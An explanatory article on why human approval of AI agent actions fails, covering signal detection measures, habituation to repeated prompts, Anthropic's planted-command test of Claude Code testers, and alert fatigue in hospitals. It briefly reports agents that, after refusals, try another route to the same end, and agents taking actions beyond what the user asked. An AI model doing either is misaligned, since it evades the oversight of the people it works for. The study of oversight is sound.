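# Human attention as a limit on oversight: alert fatigue, confirmation design and what people can verify

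## What a human check is and how to measure it

Many automated systems depend on human checks, points where a person must judge an action or result before it takes effect or before anyone relies on it. For example, a doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug after hospital software warns of an interaction, and an analyst decides whether an alarm from a network monitor indicates an attack. Each check uses some of the person's attention. Researchers in medicine, aviation and computer security have studied for decades what happens when checks require more attention than people have, and AI agents are a new case of this problem.

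An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked for permission by default before running a command or modifying a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026 the company made an automated reviewer the default for individual and team subscribers. In *Stop asking me* (2026) a programmer recalls a software release that involved merging 33 sets of changes and watching chat channels for user complaints. During the release, Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time whether it could run a command that reads log files, though the programmer had already said yes several times in that session. In Atomic Object's *Permission Fatigue Is a Security Risk*, another developer admits to allowing the fortieth request of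 the day without really reading it or the one before it.

Each of these stops is an approval request, a prompt that halts a system until a person allows or refuses a proposed action. The fortieth click is a ceremonial approval, meaning one recorded without any judgment that could have changed the outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, makes a similar distinction in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It calls oversight meaningful when a person's involvement improves the decisions, rather than being "a merely procedural formality, or symbolic gesture".

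Targets or managers can reduce an approval to a formality even when no one is lazy. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and benefit records to claim money back from welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed the notices without proper review. Polish job-centre advisers had the formal power to override an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into three categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from using it, so an adviser might have judged a case carefully and still changed nothing. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accordingly require an overseer to have both the understanding to recognise when to intervene and the control to do it. They assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

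### Attention as the cost

Before personal computers existed, the economist Herbert Simon argued that information consumes the attention of whoever receives it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (Simon, 1971, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*). He compared this to his neighbours' rabbits, since a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce (extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2015). Most of the burden of information therefore falls on the recipient. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, highlights Simon's example of a foreign office that overlooked this. Its teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world, so it bought much faster printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the officials could read the larger volume of dispatches.

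Approval requests have the same imbalance, since an agent can produce one in a fraction of a second and a person then needs perhaps twenty seconds to understand it. Simon's test for any new information system was whether it absorbs more information than it puts out. An agent that reads a thousand files and returns one clear question passes that test, but one that asks its user to approve every log query probably does not.

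### Hits, misses and the line between them

To say how good a check is, one needs a way of separating what a reviewer can see from what the reviewer is inclined to do. Psychologists have a standard tool for this, signal detection theory. NYU's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes, introduces it with a radiologist looking for a tumour on a scan: the tumour is there or it isn't, the doctor says yes or no, and four outcomes follow. For a person reviewing an agent's actions they are these:

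| | Reviewer refuses or flags it | Reviewer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Item is harmful | Hit | Miss |
| Item is harmless | False alarm | Correct pass |

(The textbook name for a correct pass is "correct rejection", because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. With approval requests the term is confusing, since the reviewer has just accepted something.)

The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the check stops, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the check stops, so it has a different denominator from the other two rates.

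The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some impression of danger, which can be pictured as a single number. Harmless items scatter in a bell curve around a low average and harmful ones around a higher average. The curves overlap because some harmless commands look alarming (deleting a whole folder of temporary files) and some harmful ones look dull. The reviewer refuses every item above some threshold. This threshold is the decision criterion, the amount of evidence the reviewer needs before calling an item harmful. The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which applies the theory to people working with automated aids, measures d′ in standard deviations and notes that at d′ = 0 the observer cannot tell signal from noise.

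Both quantities come out of the two rates. In the form that *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* uses for a perception experiment, with "catch rate" in place of "hit rate", the formulas are:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 5% becomes −1.64. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9, and a criterion c of 0.18. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards answering "no, nothing harmful here", which in an approval dialogue means clicking Allow. The sign depends on what counts as the signal. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026) the signal is correct advice, so a readiness to accept gives a negative c.

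A reviewer with d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion catches 84% of harmful items and wrongly stops 16% of harmless ones. If the criterion rises by one standard deviation, the reviewer catches 50% of the harmful items and wrongly stops about 2% of the harmless ones. If it instead falls by one standard deviation, the reviewer catches 98% and wrongly stops half of the harmless ones. The reviewer's ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones is the same in all three cases. An instruction to "be more careful" may only lower the criterion, so the reviewer catches more harmful items but also raises more false alarms. Raising d′ requires better evidence or more skill.

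Overall accuracy hides the difference. When harmful and harmless items are equally common, the percentage correct is 50% plus half the gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, according to a University of Birmingham handout. A reviewer with an 80% catch rate and 20% false alarms therefore scores 80%, and so does one with 98% and 38%, although their d′ values are about 1.7 and 2.4 and the second refuses far more readily. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied signal detection to AI oversight, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) emphasizes the problem with relying on accuracy. Evaluations that record only how often people are right, or how often they agree with the machine, cannot show whether a design has changed how much evidence people demand.

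### Why an approval rate proves nothing

Operators of approval systems usually have one number to hand, the share of requests that people approve. For Claude Code it is 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It is tempting to read so high a figure as proof that nobody is looking, but it can't carry that conclusion, or the opposite one. Take 1,000 requests of which 30 deserve refusal, and three reviewers who each refuse 30:

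| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused (of 30) | Harmless requests refused (of 970) | Approval rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 30 | 0 | 97% | no finite value |
| Reads, with mistakes | 20 | 10 | 97% | 2.7 |
| Refuses at random | 1 | 29 | 97% | about 0 |

A fourth reviewer, who approves everything, would have a 100% approval rate, just three points above the perfect reviewer's. If only 5 requests in 1,000 deserve refusal, that gap shrinks to half a point.

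The same doubt applies to agreement rates elsewhere. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. This rate could mean that the officers had good reason to trust the tool or that they had stopped judging for themselves. The ambiguity matters in practice because some designers want software to learn from past approvals which permissions to grant. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, in which case the software would be learning from clicks that expressed no preference.

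### What to measure instead

To measure a catch rate, a tester needs items whose right answer is already known. Ordinary logs rarely contain such items, because a harmful action that the reviewer missed may never be discovered, so the tester has to plant some. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells screeners whether they found them.

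Anthropic ran a similar test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. This figure may understate how often people catch such commands on real projects, because Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with its own automated reviewer, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Unlike the 97%, though, it measures whether people catch a dangerous command.

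Even this figure is incomplete, because Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the same testers, and their d′ can't be calculated without one. It would be about 0.8 if they wrongly refused 3% of harmless commands, about 1.2 if they refused 1%, and zero if they refused harmless commands as often as the dangerous one. A proper test includes items known to be harmless as well as dangerous ones, or has someone establish afterwards which refusals were mistaken.

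The test also needs enough planted errors. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 has a measured catch rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%. However, people tend to demand more evidence before flagging something when errors are rare, so a test in which errors are common will probably overstate how many the reviewer catches in normal work.

Two other easy measurements are the time each decision takes and the confidence the reviewer states with each answer. A reviewer who approves a twelve-line script one second after it appears on the screen cannot have read it. If reviewers are as confident in their misses as in their correct passes, nobody can use their stated confidence to choose cases for a second look.

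Regulation may not require these measurements. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and that someone has warned the overseer about automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Testing whether the overseer detects errors and overrides them correctly requires an experiment. Experiments are expensive, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another, which is a real objection for small firms. But if a checklist is the only test, a human check that catches no errors could still pass.

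### Base rates

Even a good check can produce mostly false alarms. What decides this is the base rate, the share of all items that are in fact harmful. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 items are harmful and that the check has a 90% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate:

- Of the 100 harmful items it flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,900 harmless items it flags 495.
- It flags 585 items in all, of which 90 are harmful: about 15%.

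So a person who investigates the flags will find nothing wrong more than five times out of six. In general, with base rate b, catch rate H and false alarm rate F, the share of flags that are correct is bH / (bH + (1 − b)F). At a base rate of 0.1%, less than 2% of the same check's flags are correct. At the original base rate of 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct.

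Accuracy is also misleading here. The check gets 9,495 of the 10,000 items right, or 95%, but letting every item through would get 99% right without stopping anything.

### The time budget

Time limits how many requests a person can check, however skilled they are. If an agent sends 100 approval requests an hour and each takes 20 seconds to read and judge, checking them takes about 33 minutes of every hour. At 180 requests, it takes the whole hour. A developer who spends only three seconds on each of the 100 requests finishes in five minutes and saves 28, which is a strong incentive to skim. These figures leave out the time it takes to return to interrupted work. In *Stop asking me*, the programmer complains that by the time you find your place again, the agent is already asking for the next permission.

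The budget also applies to flagged items. At 20 seconds each, reading the 585 flagged items takes three and a quarter hours, or a little over two minutes for each harmful item found. Reading all 10,000 items would take more than 55 hours.

### Ways a check can fail

A check can lose its power at several different points, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

- The same request returns so often without consequence that the reviewer's response to it weakens, which psychologists call habituation.
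- Most alerts need no action, and people come to neglect the few that do (alert fatigue).
- Harmful items are so rare that over a long stretch of monitoring the reviewer detects fewer of them, a fall known as the vigilance decrement.
- The system is usually right, and the reviewer accepts its output instead of looking for evidence.
- The output is longer than anyone could read in the time available.
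- The prompt shows a command, and the change that matters happens somewhere off the screen.
- The reviewer reads everything and lacks the expertise to tell a good item from a bad one.
- The reviewer sees the problem and has no authority, or no working control, to stop it.
- The reviewer refuses, and the agent tries another route to the same end, as one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* described after turning down several requests in a row.

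## How repeated approval requests lose their effect

Biologists have found habituation in every organism they have studied, from single-celled protozoa to people. It spares an organism the effort of responding to things that turn out not to matter. Approval requests are likely to cause it, because nearly all of them are harmless and they look much the same.

Most of the research on habituation to dialogs concerns security warnings on computers and phones. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, explain it with a theory from neurobiology that has these steps:

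1. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it.
2. When a warning appears again, the brain compares it with the model, automatically and unconsciously.
3. If the two match, the person pays less attention, and each repetition strengthens the model.
4. If the warning stays away for a while, the model fades and some of the attention returns.
5. If the warning comes back looking different, it no longer fits the model, and the person attends to it again.

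Because the comparison is automatic, a box that looks familiar can lose a person's attention before they have read the new words in it.

The team scanned the brains of 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same hour on five consecutive days, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 160 of security warnings, and rated how serious each warning was. Brain activity and eye movements dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling through the week. People's eyes paused on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. A night's rest restored about 0.4 of a pause, too little to offset the next day's exposure.

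Half of the warnings kept the same appearance all week. The rest rotated through four variations: a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. Attention to the varying warnings fell more slowly, even though participants saw each variation about a hundred times. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues had already found this advantage in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), using a brain scanner in one experiment and mouse movements in another.

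These results concern attention rather than behaviour, because the people in the scanner had nothing to approve. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) added a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. Participants heeded the warnings much less often as the weeks passed, but the decline was slower for those whose warnings changed appearance. According to *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), a summary from the researchers' university, small changes in appearance led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time.

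### How habituation spreads to similar dialogs

People can be habituated to a dialog they have never seen if it resembles one they have seen often. Neuroscientists call this generalisation. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found signs of it in *Trained to accept?*, a field experiment that tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent, although social psychology would predict the opposite. They tentatively suggest that people had seen so many compulsory licence agreements that they accepted anything similar without thinking.

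Any habit in that experiment had formed before it began. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) created the habit themselves. They paid 600 Americans online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a harmless notification showed the participant's score, and the participant had to click a button to continue. Half of the participants saw a security warning instead of the notification after their first picture, and the other half saw it after their fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 notifications. The warning appeared to be triggered by the website that the picture came from. Some warnings looked very similar to the notification and others did not.

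People who had dismissed the notifications paid less attention to the warning and heeded it less often, and the size of the effect depended on how similar the two looked. To test whether tiredness was the cause, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning. Tiredness should have slowed responses to the duck as well. The researchers concluded that the effect came from the resemblance rather than from fatigue. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a journal article with two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, reports that the effect is smaller when warnings look different from notifications or require a different response.

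Coding agents do badly by this standard because they typically show a request to list the files in a folder and a request to erase them in the same box with the same buttons, changing only a line of text. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants dismissed a rapid series of identical dialogs and then saw one with a different message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

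### Warnings that people heed

People do not ignore every warning, however. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used the usage statistics of Firefox and Chrome to record what people did when they met more than 25 million real security warnings. For five of the six types, most people turned back. These are the shares of warnings that users clicked through:

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
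|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, likewise found that Chrome users clicked through about a fifth of malware warnings.

A certificate error means the browser cannot confirm a website's identity. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has misconfigured the server. According to research that Akhawe and Felt cite, a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning for this reason. People mostly obeyed malware and phishing warnings, which were nearly always right, but overrode many of the less reliable certificate warnings.

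People also clicked through warnings more often and more quickly when they met the error frequently. The most common certificate error made up 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, which made up 17.6% of warnings. Users clicked through about half of the warnings for the most common error within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

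Part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates probably arises because Firefox by default stored a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site and clicks through to another nine times. In Firefox that person has clicked through one warning out of two, and in Chrome nine out of ten. Chrome's users also saw more warnings, so they may have paid less attention to each. A coding agent that asks again about a command its user has just approved has the same flaw.

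Technical skill may not stop people from clicking through warnings, which matters because most users of coding agents are programmers. In Akhawe and Felt's study, Firefox users on Linux, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and the researchers inferred skill from the choice of software without measuring it.

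### A dangerous command among routine requests

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, the research firm that ran the sessions changed only the text of one prompt, so the dangerous command appeared in the same box the tester had been clicking all session. The catch rate was 13.6%, close to the 14% who noticed the changed dialog in the earlier experiment, though the tasks were too different for the similarity to mean much.

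Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a model that judges proposed actions in place of a person. The reviewer stopped 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that it blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused only 6 that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
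| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the reviewer and a tester both had to approve a command before it could run, they would have stopped 943 of the commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the reviewer alone, and the tester would have had to answer every prompt. If their mistakes were unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. They caught 6, so they tended to miss the same commands as the reviewer. This calculation applies to people who see every request, and someone who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better.

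The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Either habituation or tiredness could explain this decline, and the study had no equivalent of the yellow duck to tell them apart. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

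Habituation within the session also cannot explain most of the misses, because even the early testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some testers may already have been habituated by similar tools, since a night's rest restores only part of a person's attention. Others may have seen no reason to read carefully in a test environment.

### How far to trust the study

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. The test environment is a more specific problem. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what.

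Browser research suggests that people heed warnings less often in artificial settings. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 experiment in which 53% of all participants clicked through a certificate warning at a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In a later laboratory study, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Laboratory participants heeded an older version of Firefox's certificate warning between 20% and 45% of the time, while Firefox users at home heeded the 2013 version 67% of the time. The change in wording may explain some of this difference, and the setting probably explains some as well.

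The testers therefore probably did worse than they would have done on their own projects. The largest improvement the browser figures allow is from 20% to 67%, a factor of a little over three. If the testers' catch rate rose by the same factor, it would be about 46%, roughly half the automated reviewer's rate. Applying a browser result to coding agents is a rough comparison, but it suggests that the setting alone does not explain the gap between the testers and the automated reviewer.

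Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven read every prompt and the others read none, or that every tester read about a seventh of the prompts. Only in the first case could a company look for the careful reviewers and send them the important requests. Planting several dangerous commands per tester would have shown which explanation was right. It might also have shown whether people become more careful after a mistake, but only if they were told about it.

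The automated reviewer's 89% catch rate, like the testers' 13.6%, is reported without a false alarm rate, and a reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic reports elsewhere that an earlier version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of its employees' ordinary commands, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%.

The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study is better evidence of whether people read the prompts than of how well they judge a difficult one. When Anthropic introduced the reviewer, it wrote that someone who carefully approves every action would arguably be worse off switching to it. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

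The programmer Simon Willison (2026), writing on his weblog the day after the announcement, accepted that asking people to click OK every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the reviewer still let through 11% of the commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation that the reviewer resists instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads. An experiment by Yan, summarised in *Let the Agent Do It?*, gives some independent support to the finding about people. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

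### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic's usage records show that many people turn off approval prompts for some commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive as the first, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% refer to all users or only to those who have written a rule. If they refer to all users, nearly half let Claude Code run almost anything without asking; if they refer only to those with a rule, about a quarter of all users do.

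The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% of users had switched the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Nobody sees a request in those sessions, so there is no catch rate to measure.

The approval rate rose from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account to 97% in August 2026, so refusals fell from 7 in every 100 requests to 3. Fading attention would explain the fall, but agents proposing fewer bad commands would explain it equally well. The same users still rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

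*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle the requests. Its researchers interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey:

- 47.7% said that they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said that they skim them.
- 20.6% said that they approve by default.
- 33.6% said that they had become less careful over time.

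One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but similar requests kept coming and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose, which was to work faster. A third found it exhausting to pay attention to each request but did so anyway.

The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers whom the researchers found through professional contacts and social media. The researchers suspect that it understates how many practitioners grow careless. Nearly half of the practitioners say they read carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command. The two groups differ, so this doesn't prove that the practitioners misjudge themselves, but it is a reason not to use a survey in place of a planted test.

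However, many practitioners said they check some requests more closely than others. About three quarters (76.6%) said they do this for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% for unexpected requests. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent was working in an isolated environment where it could do little damage. Rationing attention in these ways is sensible as long as the person looks at each request long enough to see which kind it is.

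### Carelessness or a reasonable response

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that people who reject security advice are often acting rationally. Following the advice takes effort from everyone every day, while the attack it guards against would harm only a few of them. Akhawe and Felt say that clicking through a false certificate warning may likewise be safe and rational.

The same calculation works for approval requests. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a careful reader spends 20 seconds on each request and catches 85% of the harmful ones, while a skimmer spends three seconds and catches 15%. Reading 1,000 requests instead of skimming them takes an extra 4.7 hours and stops 0.7 more harmful actions on average, so each additional catch takes nearly seven hours. That is worth the time if the harmful action would delete the customer database, but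 not if it would delete a scratch file that takes ten minutes to recreate.

A person must read a request to learn whether it is harmless or harmful. Out of 1,000 requests, approving without reading can be right for 999 and ruinous for one. The person deciding may not bear the whole loss. Careful reading takes time out of a developer's own working day, but if the database is lost, the employer and its customers suffer too. Skipping the reading can therefore be reasonable for the developer but bad for everyone as a group.

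The rational account fits the browser figures well, since people heeded the warnings that were usually true, but it doesn't fit all of the evidence. A red background or a jiggle slowed the loss of attention, even though neither indicates how likely an attack is. The participants who sorted pictures of Batman had learned only that their score notifications were harmless, which gave them no reason to think a security warning was harmless too, yet they heeded it less. Habituation predicts that mistake, which people would not make if they were weighing the benefit of heeding the warning against the effort.

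Both processes are probably at work. People reasonably decide that most requests aren't worth 20 seconds of reading, and habituation then makes it harder for them to notice the one that is. Telling them to concentrate harder does little about either process. Reading still takes just as long, and Vance and colleagues conclude from the brain scans that training people to try harder is not enough on its own, because the loss of attention is automatic.

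## Alert fatigue in hospitals and security teams

An approval request appears whenever an agent reaches a certain kind of action, even if nothing suggests that the action is harmful. An alert appears because software has detected a possible problem, such as a drug interaction, a stopped heart or a laptop contacting a criminal's server. Each alert is therefore right or wrong, and people respond to new alerts according to how often earlier ones were right. Browser users, for example, obeyed the reliable malware warnings and overrode the unreliable certificate warnings.

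People tend to act on a signal about as often as acting on it has paid off, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. If one alert in twenty is real and nobody can tell which without investigating, someone who follows this pattern will investigate about one alert in twenty and miss about 95% of the real ones. Alert fatigue may partly be probability matching.

### Overload and desensitisation

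*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two other explanations. Overload means staff receive more alerts than they have the time or concentration to sort. Desensitisation, which is close to habituation, means they respond less to an alert the more often they see it. A hospital should remove uninformative alerts or simplify the work if the cause is overload, and retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation.

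The researchers tested both on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. The table divides the clinicians at the median of each measure and gives the share of reminders they accepted:

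| Measure | Clinicians above the median | Clinicians below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |
| Patients per year | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |

A repeat here is the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. After adjustment for the other factors, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of visits made no difference. Drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

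To test for desensitisation, the researchers checked whether acceptance of new reminders declined after they were introduced. Only six new reminders had enough data. Acceptance of one peaked early and then fell, but it was a flu vaccination reminder, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined. The remaining three had no clear pattern.

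The researchers concluded that their data fit overload and not desensitisation. But six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians who saw 4,000 reminders a year may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before a new one appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an experiment by Embi and Leonard in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The finding about repeats fits either explanation. Ancker and colleagues counted repeats towards overload because each one takes effort to dismiss, but seeing the same reminder about the same patient again would probably also desensitise someone.

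The overload explanation also has problems. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, not fewer as the explanation predicts. The researchers suspect that these clinicians simply had patients on more drugs, and they had no data on time pressure. An earlier review they cite found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share clinicians overrode. But they also cite a study that supports overload. Experts reviewed patients' charts to find inappropriate overrides, and the only factor associated with these was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time.

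A hospital doesn't have to settle the question before it cuts repeats, since both explanations predict that this would help.

### Why an override is often correct

After clinicians in the New York study overrode a drug alert once, they overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. These repeat overrides may be reflexive, but they may also be reasonable, because a doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together usually has no reason to decide differently at the next prescription.

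In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts. They estimate that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Estimates of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a spread for an average to mean much.

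The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts help explain why the override rate is so high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. In 33% of the overrides, the physician said they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27.1% they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. So in about 60% of overrides the physician claimed to be following the advice, but the alert still counted as overridden because the prescription went ahead. However, physicians may choose a reason from the menu as a formality, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that reasons such as "will monitor" reveal little about fatigue.

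Many alerts are also irrelevant to the patient. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* checked 382 alerts against medical records and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A physician who overrode all 382 would have been right 354 times but would have dismissed the 28 relevant alerts. The researchers deliberately chose drugs whose alerts physicians often override, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher elsewhere.

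*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals whose software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts. Reviewers who assessed a sample most often judged overrides inappropriate when the alert was about a drug allergy, where a mistake can cause anything from hives to anaphylactic shock.

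An override rate therefore has the same defect as an approval rate, because it doesn't separate good refusals from bad ones. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported whether overrides were appropriate and only one defined alert fatigue measurably. Ray and colleagues propose measuring it as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes, but nobody has yet validated this measure.

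They also suggest comparing types of alert. If people have tired of alerts in general, they should override every type at a similar rate. In one study they discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Prescribers may have underestimated how serious those alerts in particular were, in which case stating the severity more clearly might help more than showing fewer alerts.

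### Alarms at the bedside

Intensive-care monitors raise an alarm when a vital sign crosses a limit or the heart's rhythm appears to change. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

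Four nurse scientists judged the accuracy of 12,671 alarms of six types, all concerning heart rhythm, and found 88.8% of them false:

| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm, no effective heartbeat) | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 87.7% |
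| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 96.7% |

One patient whose heartbeat gave a weak electrical signal produced 45% of these alarms, so the overall figure might be quite different in another month. It also excludes alarms for blood pressure and breathing, whose accuracy the nurses did not judge.

A correct alarm may still need no action. Accelerated ventricular rhythm accounted for a third of the alarms that the nurses judged, and guidelines recommend no treatment for it. The manufacturer's default was a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to an audible warning.

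Ventricular tachycardia normally needs treatment only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. The alarm for it sounded needlessly thousands of times. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 of these alarms were correct, and 12 of those were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds. Those 12 episodes were life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

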